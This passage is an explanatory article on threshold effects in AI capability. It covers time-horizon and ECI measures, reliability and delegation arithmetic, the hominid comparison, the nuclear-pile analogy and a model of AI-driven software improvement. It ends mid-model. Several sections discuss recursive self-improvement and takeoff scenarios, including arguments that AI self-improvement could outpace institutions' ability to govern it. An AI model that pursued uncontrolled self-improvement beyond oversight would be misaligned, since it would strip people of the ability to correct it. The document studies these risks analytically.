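# Threshold effects in AI capability: when a small gain makes a system transformative

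## What it means for an AI system to be just below a threshold

A threshold effect in artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a small change in what a system can do leads to a large change in its effects. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of research. AI systems already write code, run experiments and search the literature for researchers, and each generation does this somewhat better than the last. The pace of discovery may increase just as gradually, or a system may stay just short of transforming research for a while, with modest results, and then transform it after an improvement no bigger than the ones before. Research on AI itself gets the most attention because a system that speeds it up also shortens the time until its own successor is built.

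The argument that this could happen runs in five steps:

1. Capability, meaning what a system can do under test, rises gradually from model to model. (Disputed, because nobody has a scale of capability with equal steps.)
2. Some effects of capability begin only above a certain level. (Disputed, and the centre of the disagreement.)
3. A system can therefore be close to that level with little to show for it. (Disputed.)
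4. A small further gain then has a large effect. (Disputed, along with what counts as small.)
5. The time just before the crossing therefore matters for policy. (Follows from the other four, though it leaves open what to do with the time.)

If the effects of AI grow in proportion to capability, no level is special, and steps 2, 3 and 4 all fail. But someone can accept step 2 and still reject step 3. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay on which effects of AI will arrive first, makes roughly this case. It argues that technological progress rarely has large discontinuities, so systems that fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what people do with their minds) should already be able to change a great deal. On that view, a system just below the threshold would already have substantial visible effects. The essay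 also grants that uptake can be swift and feel sudden once a technology reaches a certain quality. This is close to step 4, and it is compatible with smooth progress in the technology itself.

The essay uses the term "silent intelligence explosion" for the path on which steps 3 and 4 hold in full. On this path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid gains, so institutions would face extremely advanced systems in a world much like today's. Forethought does not think the case for planning mainly around this path is robust. It supports step 5 for a different reason, which is that people can no longer prepare for a transformation after it has happened.

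### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has three meanings in this debate. A usefulness threshold is the capability at which using a system for a given kind of work becomes worthwhile, or at which people no longer need to check or repeat its work. It depends on both the system and the task, so one model can be above it for some tasks and below it for others. A feedback threshold is the point at which improvements in AI speed up further improvement by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. A policy threshold is a capability level at which a company's framework or a law requires stronger safeguards.

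A hypothetical model called Wren repairs failed training runs so reliably that its developer's engineers no longer check its fixes, which puts it above the usefulness threshold for that work. It is still below the threshold for proposing new experiments, because only one proposal in forty is worth trying and reading the other thirty-nine takes a researcher longer than coming up with an idea unaided.

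Suppose an AI model called Wren makes its developer's research 20% faster. The easy discoveries have already been made, so the next improvement of the same size needs 40% more work than the last and will take about a sixth longer (1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17). Wren is below the feedback threshold, which in this example is a 40% speed-up. Meanwhile, the company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can do a junior engineer's job, and Wren passed that test months ago. The company must therefore apply strong safeguards to a model that is nowhere near sustaining its own improvement. A framework could also make the opposite mistake and set its level so high that a system reaches the feedback threshold before it triggers the safeguards.

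Somebody declares when a system has crossed a policy threshold, but nobody announces the crossing of a usefulness or feedback threshold, and people may recognise it only afterwards. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, placed its model GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" level for AI self-improvement and kept the sibling model GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to the company's safety report as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Calling a system "near-threshold" therefore means little without specifying which threshold and, for a usefulness threshold, which task.

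### Two routes to a large effect

AI can transform research in two ways. The first is uplift, which means that people in any field work faster or better with AI than without it. Forethought describes one possible future in which research speeds up across the board but still needs humans, while the world absorbs a wide range of new technologies and an explosion in AI capability begins only later. The effects of uplift could be enormous. But if a system triples the output of biologists, their output stays at that level until somebody builds a better system, because better biology does not make the system any better at helping biologists.

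On the second route, AI helps improve AI. Whatever a system adds to this year's research goes into the model that helps with next year's, so only this route can feed on itself. The first route also contributes to the second, because faster chip design makes computing cheaper and a richer economy has more to invest in AI, but those effects depend on factories and budgets and are likely to be slower.

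The two routes overlap when the uplift goes to AI researchers, and this overlap accounts for much of what anyone has observed so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that people remained in control of the work and that much of the acceleration came from their use of models as research assistants.

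The second route goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else. The 1959 version requires less, since the machine has to be good enough at only one activity, and it is closer to today's threshold argument. Neither passage accounts for research getting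 harder as it advances. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on that, and researchers use formal models of the loop to try to settle the question.

The modern name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, and authors differ on how much human involvement the term allows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. It treats "full" recursive self-improvement separately, and the company says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue that. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the broad definition, but not at OpenAI under the narrow one, since the company says humans are still central to its AI development. Headlines about whether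 it has "begun" often depend on which definition is used. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey of 25 AI experts, all but two of whom said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample is small and "could" is a weak word, but the survey shows that Good's idea has serious supporters in the field.

### Why "human-level" is a poor name

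People often call the point at which all this happens "human-level AI", but AI systems do not reach human ability in every skill at once. The models that METR tested in late 2026 could finish very long programming tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. By the time a system has every skill that some job requires, it will probably be far better than people at several of them and still worse at things the job doesn't involve.

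A system can also reach a result without the skills people use to reach it. Chess programs overtook grandmasters by searching vastly more positions, while grandmasters arguably still had better intuition for the game. Go programs that beat the best professionals turned out to have blind spots that much weaker players could exploit. An AI system doing research might similarly make up for poor judgment about research directions by trying a large number of them at once, provided each experiment takes few resources. So a system may not need to match people at everything to cross a feedback threshold.

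Matching a researcher of ordinary ability may not be enough to make a system transformative. One copy would add about as much to a field as one more hire. The system would matter because a company could run thousands of copies day and night, but whether it can do so depends on price and the supply of computing power, which a label based on ability doesn't cover.

### Two measures of capability

Judging whether a system is close to a threshold requires a measure of its capability. Two measures are in common use, and the better known is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR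 hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon thus describes how difficult the tasks are, and the AI system usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

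The current figure is about a working week. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of that length, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand, and long horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR's January 2026 task set, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The November update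 added much longer tasks, so the notice concerns figures from the older set.

Time horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that they were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within AI research, the tasks people do are messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment.

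The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve, which Epoch AI writes as

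score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The larger α is, the more the benchmark behaves like a threshold: the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/α points.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, about three points higher at 142.0, scored 19%. Fitting the curve to this pair alone gives an α of about 0.3, which means that going from 10% to 90% would take roughly 14 ECI points. This is only a rough estimate, but it describes a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five ECI points. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved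 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports.

Neither measure defines a "small" gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model passing through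 that range could multiply its time horizon while improving very little. Anyone who claims that a small gain carried a system over a threshold therefore has to say on which scale the gain was small.

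## The view that a small improvement can make a system suddenly useful

### Catching up with what people already use

One version of the argument avoids the problem of scale by comparing a system with whatever people would otherwise use. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, made it in *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Digital cameras were niche until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid camera, and then they took over the market in a couple of years. Resolution improved throughout, but it only mattered to most buyers once it was as good as the alternative.

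In his more modest AI example, Mollick asked AI models to transcribe camera sales figures from an old PDF. GPT-4 had done badly at similar jobs earlier in the year, partly because of flaws in its vision, and the graphs it produced were nonsense. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nearly flawless. He decided to give this kind of work to AI from then on, though he still planned to check the results, "at least until I let my guard down".

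Mollick's account is one user's experience, and his post gives no figure for how much better the newer models were. He concedes that it is hard to measure when an AI system crosses a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched GPT-4o on many benchmarks, yet he and many other users felt that it had passed a threshold in understanding complex language. A gain in convenience can also be enough to cross a threshold. Claude's feature for writing and running small programs did less than the one GPT-4 had offered for over a year, but Mollick found it more useful because it was faster and easier to use. He recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and trying them again on each new model. This is a crude way to find out which usefulness thresholds a system is near.

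Progress towards a fixed rival is also hard to see from results alone. In chess, the Elo rating system predicts a player's share of the points from the player's rating lead d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points a year on a grandmaster whose rating never changes. Going from 1,000 points behind to 600 behind takes eight years and raises its expected score from 0.3% to 3%, which the grandmaster would barely notice. Going from 200 points behind to 200 ahead also takes eight years, but raises its expected score from 24% to 76%.

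The curve is not very abrupt, though. This program would take about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%. The change is sudden in a market because each person either buys a digital camera or doesn't. If every buyer picks the better of two products, sales can switch from one to the other while the difference in quality is tiny.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that such thresholds produce jumps in value. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would pay much more for the better gun and value for money would not jump. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well supported it is. The argument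 also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. General-purpose models cross many thresholds that their developers probably never thought about, such as reading sales charts in old PDFs. The argument applies better to automating AI research, which developers badly want to do and already spend heavily on.

### Why long tasks magnify small gains in reliability

Research tasks have many steps, so small improvements can have an unusually large effect. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. The system therefore completes tasks of ln 0.5 / ln q steps half the time.

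| Success rate per step | Success rate on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

A gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy takes the system from failing most 100-step tasks to completing nine out of ten. The same gain is a tenfold cut in mistakes, from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and that sounds much less like a small improvement. Which description is better depends on how hard the last mistakes are to remove.

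For success on a 100-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall from about 2.3% to about 0.1%, which is roughly four and a half halvings. The number of halvings is the same for a task of any length, and each one doubles the length of task the system can complete. If that length doubles about every 3.6 months, as recent reports of METR's results suggest, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 16 months. That is fast for a university or a regulator, but a developer that releases several models a year would see intermediate success rates along the way.

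Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and then tested how many steps language models can carry out correctly when a task needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though they had almost no room to improve on the first step.

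The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, those lengths correspond to success rates per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the three models, even though GPT-5 did eighteen times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding up a list is an artificial task, and the paper describes improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan.

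Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) has a constant risk of failing per minute, its 50% time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

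On this model, the time horizon falls steeply as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so he calculated that agents would reach 90% on tasks of a given length about two years after they reached 50%, and 99% about four years after. Each further "nine" of reliability would take two more years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each would take about one year. A system could therefore pass the usefulness threshold for first drafts, where failures do little harm, years before it passes the threshold for work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

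### When mistakes are not independent

All of this assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose instead that mistakes are completely clustered, so that the system gets every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the remaining one. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Raising the rate per step to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, so when mistakes cluster in this way, a small gain in reliability per step produces only a small gain in completed tasks.

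Real mistakes fall somewhere in between. In the adding experiment, models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The assumption of a constant error rate may therefore be more realistic for those models than for earlier ones.

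The argument largely holds for agents that can correct their mistakes, although the numbers change. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.5% and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If a later version repairs nine out of ten, it completes 90%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. A modest improvement in self-correction can therefore also have a large effect.

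METR's data do not fit a constant risk very well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis after seeing a new analysis that fitted the data with an extra number, k, for how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. Ord also pointed out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He called those horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

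Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show whether the risk falls within a task, because each point on them comes from different tasks. If some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one, the average success rate drops off more slowly than it would with a single rate. The risk then appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it never changes within any of them. Zhao simulated exactly this situation, and the standard fit gave a k of 0.53. (Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

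Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the risk falls, succeeding twice is harder, because the second half of a long task is safer than a fresh start. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model for which succeeding twice was reliably harder. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases, it was reliably easier, which points to a rising risk. The newer release gave the same result for most of the top models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated. These results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that repeated attempts at a task are independent. An apparent rise in risk may also only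 mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

The value of k matters to the threshold argument because it determines how quickly success on a task climbs from 10% to 90%. If each doubling of the time horizon stretches the whole curve and takes 3.6 months, the climb takes the 16 months worked out above with a k of 1, and more than two years with a k of 0.6. With a k of 2, which is close to Zhao's middle estimate for the top models in the newer release, it takes about eight months. The low and high values can both be right, because 0.6 describes an average over many tasks and 2 describes a single task. In that case, success on individual tasks would climb from 10% to 90% in well under a year, at a different time for each task, while METR's average rose slowly.

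### When delegation starts to pay

A system becomes useful when somebody decides to give it work, and that decision has its own threshold. In *Management as AI superpower*, a later post on One Useful Thing, Mollick describes the decision as a trade-off that depends on how long the task takes by hand, how likely the AI's attempt is to be good enough, and how long it takes to request and evaluate that attempt.

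Suppose a task takes a researcher 60 minutes by hand. Specifying it for an AI system and checking the result takes 30 minutes, and if the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand after all. If p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, the expected time in minutes is

30 + 60(1 − p)

Delegating saves time on average only if p, the AI's chance of success, is above 0.5. At 49%, it wastes 36 seconds on average, and at 51% it saves 36 seconds. The benefit is negligible, but a researcher who wants to save time should switch from never delegating the task to always delegating it. Recorded AI use on the task would then jump from zero to 100%, while the researcher's output would barely change. A sudden rise in adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI has suddenly started to matter.

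Past the break-even point, the benefit grows steadily with the success rate. Delegation saves 6 minutes at a success rate of 60% and 24 minutes at 90%. It can never save more than 30 minutes, because specifying the task and checking the result still take 30 minutes, so even a perfect system would only double the researcher's speed.

The threshold can also change while the system stays the same. Delegation saves time on average whenever p is greater than the time for specifying and checking divided by the time for doing the task by hand. If better tools cut specifying and checking from 30 minutes to 20, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, and a system that succeeds 40% of the time becomes worth using. This may have happened with the Claude feature that Mollick preferred for its convenience. Longer tasks also lower the threshold if checking them takes a smaller share of the time.

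In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI compared its models and others with experienced professionals on realistic work tasks. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on the subset that OpenAI published, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. GPT-5.2 later tied with or beat the professionals 72% of the time, and Mollick calculated from this that delegating every task would save an average of three hours out of seven. He allows an hour for evaluation, which would make the saving about four hours, but using the reviewers' 109 minutes gives three.

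Checking is a bottleneck in this workflow because AI does not speed it up, which limits the speed of the whole. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, calculates that checking takes 27% of the professional's time. Unless checking gets faster, the workflow therefore cannot become more than about 3.7 times faster, however good the model is. For GPT-5, the paper can only put the speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how many drafts the professional accepts and how long the others take to fix. OpenAI's much-quoted figure of about 100 times counts only the model's working time.

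A larger step comes when people can stop checking. In the researcher's example, suppose specifying the task takes 5 of the 30 minutes and checking takes 25. Without checking, each task takes the researcher 5 minutes, but failures go uncaught. Suppose each uncaught failure adds an average of 40 hours of later work, because other experiments build on it. The expected time per task is then 5 + 2,400(1 − p) minutes, and skipping the check saves time on average once p is above about 98.9%.

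At a 98.9% success rate, both methods take about 31 minutes, because the time saved by not checking equals the expected time lost to failures. If the success rate rises one more percentage point, to 99.9%, the total falls to about seven minutes. That last point makes the researcher about four times as fast, while the whole increase from 50% to 98.9% only made the researcher about twice as fast.

The exact numbers depend on the made-up figure for the time lost to a failure. If an uncaught failure wasted 10 hours instead of 40, dropping the check would save time once the success rate reached about 95%. In general, checking limits the benefit, and further gains in reliability matter much more once the check is removed. An automatic test can remove this limit at a lower success rate. If a program could check the result as well as the researcher does, a success rate of 90% would be enough to bring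 the expected time down to 11 minutes. This is one reason to expect the second step sooner in programming, where a test can often show whether the code works, than in choosing research questions, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

The step also depends on people noticing when it is safe to stop checking. Mollick's remark about letting his guard down describes someone who stops because checking has become tedious. Researchers who do that at a 95% success rate, when each failure loses them 40 hours, would feel much faster while losing two hours per task on average to mistakes they discover later.

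### One missing ability

These arguments concern one task at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They answer the supplement's title question with "Probably" and think that a single change could make a system much more capable at all kinds of tasks.

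They suggest that AI systems may lack some ability that limits all their others, most likely good long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Humans never had this handicap, so human history is a poor guide to what would happen once it was fixed. Something might "click". They also consider the possibility that human intelligence needed many ingredients at once, each of them good enough, and that AI systems already have most of these, with one still missing. They write that, for all anyone knows, a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing one.

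A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a research project needs five abilities, and the chance of completing it is the product of their reliabilities. If four of the abilities are 95% reliable and memory is 10% reliable, the system completes about 8% of projects. Making one of the four strong abilities perfect raises that to less than 9%, so years of visible progress in programming or mathematics could barely change the result. Raising memory to 90% instead would increase the completion rate to about 73%.

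In this model, the decisive improvement raises memory from 10% to 90%, which is a large gain in memory itself. It is small only in that it changes one ability out of five, or may take little engineering. The argument about reliability is different because it involves a system getting slightly better at everything it does. A developer watching benchmark scores might foresee the reliability gain, because the scores keep rising, but would foresee the arrival of a missing ability only if it had a benchmark for that ability.

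Another assumption of the model is that nobody else can supply what the system lacks. In its discussion of uneven skills, AI Impacts objects that new technology usually complements people before it replaces them. Drivers benefit from computer navigation, for example, even if their cars can't drive themselves. Similarly, a researcher can remind an AI system of last month's results, and a file of notes can partly replace long-term memory. With enough such help, a system with four strong abilities would already be valuable, and fixing the fifth would matter less. AI Impacts accepts that this does not work for every ability, since a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that drives unsafely.

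People can probably make up for an AI system's poor memory more easily in some kinds of work than in others. It is easy to remind one assistant about one project, but hard to remind thousands of copies at once. A missing ability could therefore matter little for uplift, where a person is present anyway, but a great deal for research that runs without people.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how far away such a threshold is. They write that it might take a model three or four times larger, or an entirely new architecture and a decade of research. This uncertainty makes the claim difficult to test. If a system can be one ability short of a transformation and show few signs of it, modest results today are consistent with the threshold being close, far away or nonexistent. Yudkowsky and Soares also say their main argument does not depend on thresholds, since they expect AI to surpass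 humans eventually, whether quickly or slowly. They use the possibility of a threshold to argue for acting early.

### What the comparison with other hominids shows

The best-known evidence for a large threshold effect in intelligence is humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee brain, and that the most obvious difference is that it is three or four times larger. Humans have no special module for engineering that explains why they went to the moon and chimpanzees did not. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, yet the gap between the two species' abilities became enormous in a short time by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if small steps led to such a gap once, small steps could do so again in AI.

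They acknowledge that whatever made the difference for humans may not be a threshold for AI systems, because these systems learned from human language and science from the beginning. If the crucial step was language, AI has already taken it. Size alone is not a promising candidate either. A note to their text gives about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, or about five quadruplings in four years. Models became far more useful over that time, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives no particular reason to think the next quadrupling will be the decisive one.

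The main reply is what *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the changing selection pressures argument, and the paper quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version of it. Chimpanzees did not evolve mainly to make tools, do science or pass on culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes that natural selection had not favored would have made them much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful, so they should make simple and valuable changes as soon as they can, which leaves fewer to arrive all at once.

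AI Impacts makes the same reply, adding that if evolution had selected for the kind of success humans have had, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Such animals would have fallen in the gap between chimpanzees and humans. AI Impacts also questions whether individual humans are so much more intelligent than other apes, since much of human success may come from groups, which can share and accumulate discoveries through language.

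The reply weakens the argument considerably, because it explains how the gap could have opened even if usefulness rises smoothly with intelligence. The gap is therefore no longer strong evidence for a natural threshold, though the reply does not rule one out for AI. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion of Christiano's argument, argues that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved somehow. The important question is whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent changes in their own systems until late.

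A defender of the hominid argument can add that evolution, without looking for it, found a modest change that helped with almost everything at once, from astronomy to metallurgy. This suggests that such changes are possible in the design of minds, and people looking for them might find another. The reply explains why evolution took so long, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will find every valuable change in order of size, smallest first.

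The argument for gradual progress is most convincing for abilities that developers can measure and train for. Programming is the obvious example, and it has improved in many steps. Long-term memory is probably another. Developers know that their systems lack it, so they are likely to build many partial solutions before they have a good one, and each should bring part of the benefit. When a weakness is known and worth fixing, a single decisive fix after a long wait seems unlikely.

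The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody measures well. Judgment about which research questions to pursue is hard to score, and developers mostly train on tasks they can score. If research progress depends on such an ability, the ability might improve only as a side effect of training for something else, much as the ability to do science did in human ancestors. A developer could then pass an important threshold without aiming for it.

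## The view that AI research has a critical point

Some argue that the threshold lies in the research process rather than in a task or an ability. If each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress sustains itself, but with fewer than one it depends on a steady supply of human effort.

### The comparison with a nuclear pile

In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, although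 the 57th layer was just like the ones before it.

Suppose one pile has a k of 0.9994, another has a k of 1.0006, and both start with 100 fissions. After 100 generations, the first is down to 94 fissions per generation and the second is up to 106. After 10,000 generations, the first has practically stopped and the second has reached about 40,000. The small difference in k determines whether the reaction dies out or grows, but it takes many generations to show.

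Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes. The growth was slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission appear after a delay, often of many seconds, and at 1.0006 the reaction could not grow without them. At 1.02, the immediate neutrons alone would have been enough, and the output would have doubled in a fraction of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines that some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction intensified. Nobody could then have thrown in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in time. A surprise of this kind did happen with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, whose designers wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in it was inert.

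The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than people often draw from it. Passing 1 was uneventful, and the danger would have come from going well past it. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that AI's self-improvement stays governable only because certain delays slow it enough for institutions to act, and that these delays are eroding.

A pile also gives some warning. Below the threshold, each stray neutron sets off a chain that adds up to 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi's team could follow the rising counts as the pile grew. If AI research works like this, human ideas should have increasingly large effects as the threshold approaches. But the full effect takes many rounds to appear. With a k of 0.9, five rounds of follow-up improvements bring the total to only 4.7 of the eventual 10, and those rounds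 would take two and a half years if each took six months.

The comparison fails in other ways. Physicists could calculate k in advance from measurements of their materials, but nobody has reliably measured the equivalent for AI research. The pile's k also stayed nearly constant during the experiment, because the reaction used up almost none of the uranium. In AI research, k falls as researchers make the easiest discoveries and rises as better AI can take over more of the work.

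Some self-improvement loops also stop at once. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, can translate an improved version of itself. The result runs faster but is no better at finding further improvements. In the exchange *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky uses self-optimising compilers as an example of a loop that doesn't take off, and says that most AI systems won't either. The economist Robin Hanson replies that this leaves open which ones would. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later reframed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", a quantity researchers can try to estimate. It is the amount of further improvement a system gets by using its abilities to improve itself.

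### A simple model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do all the work of improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. "Software" means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and model design.

They start with a toy example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings instead require three papers and then four and a half, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the work required for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two,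 because the workforce doubles each time.

The general version needs two equations. Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of the software, both measured relative to a starting value of 1. The first equation describes how research turns into better software:

S = R^r

The exponent r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research R. If r is 2, doubling R quadruples S, and if r is 0.5, R has to quadruple before S doubles.

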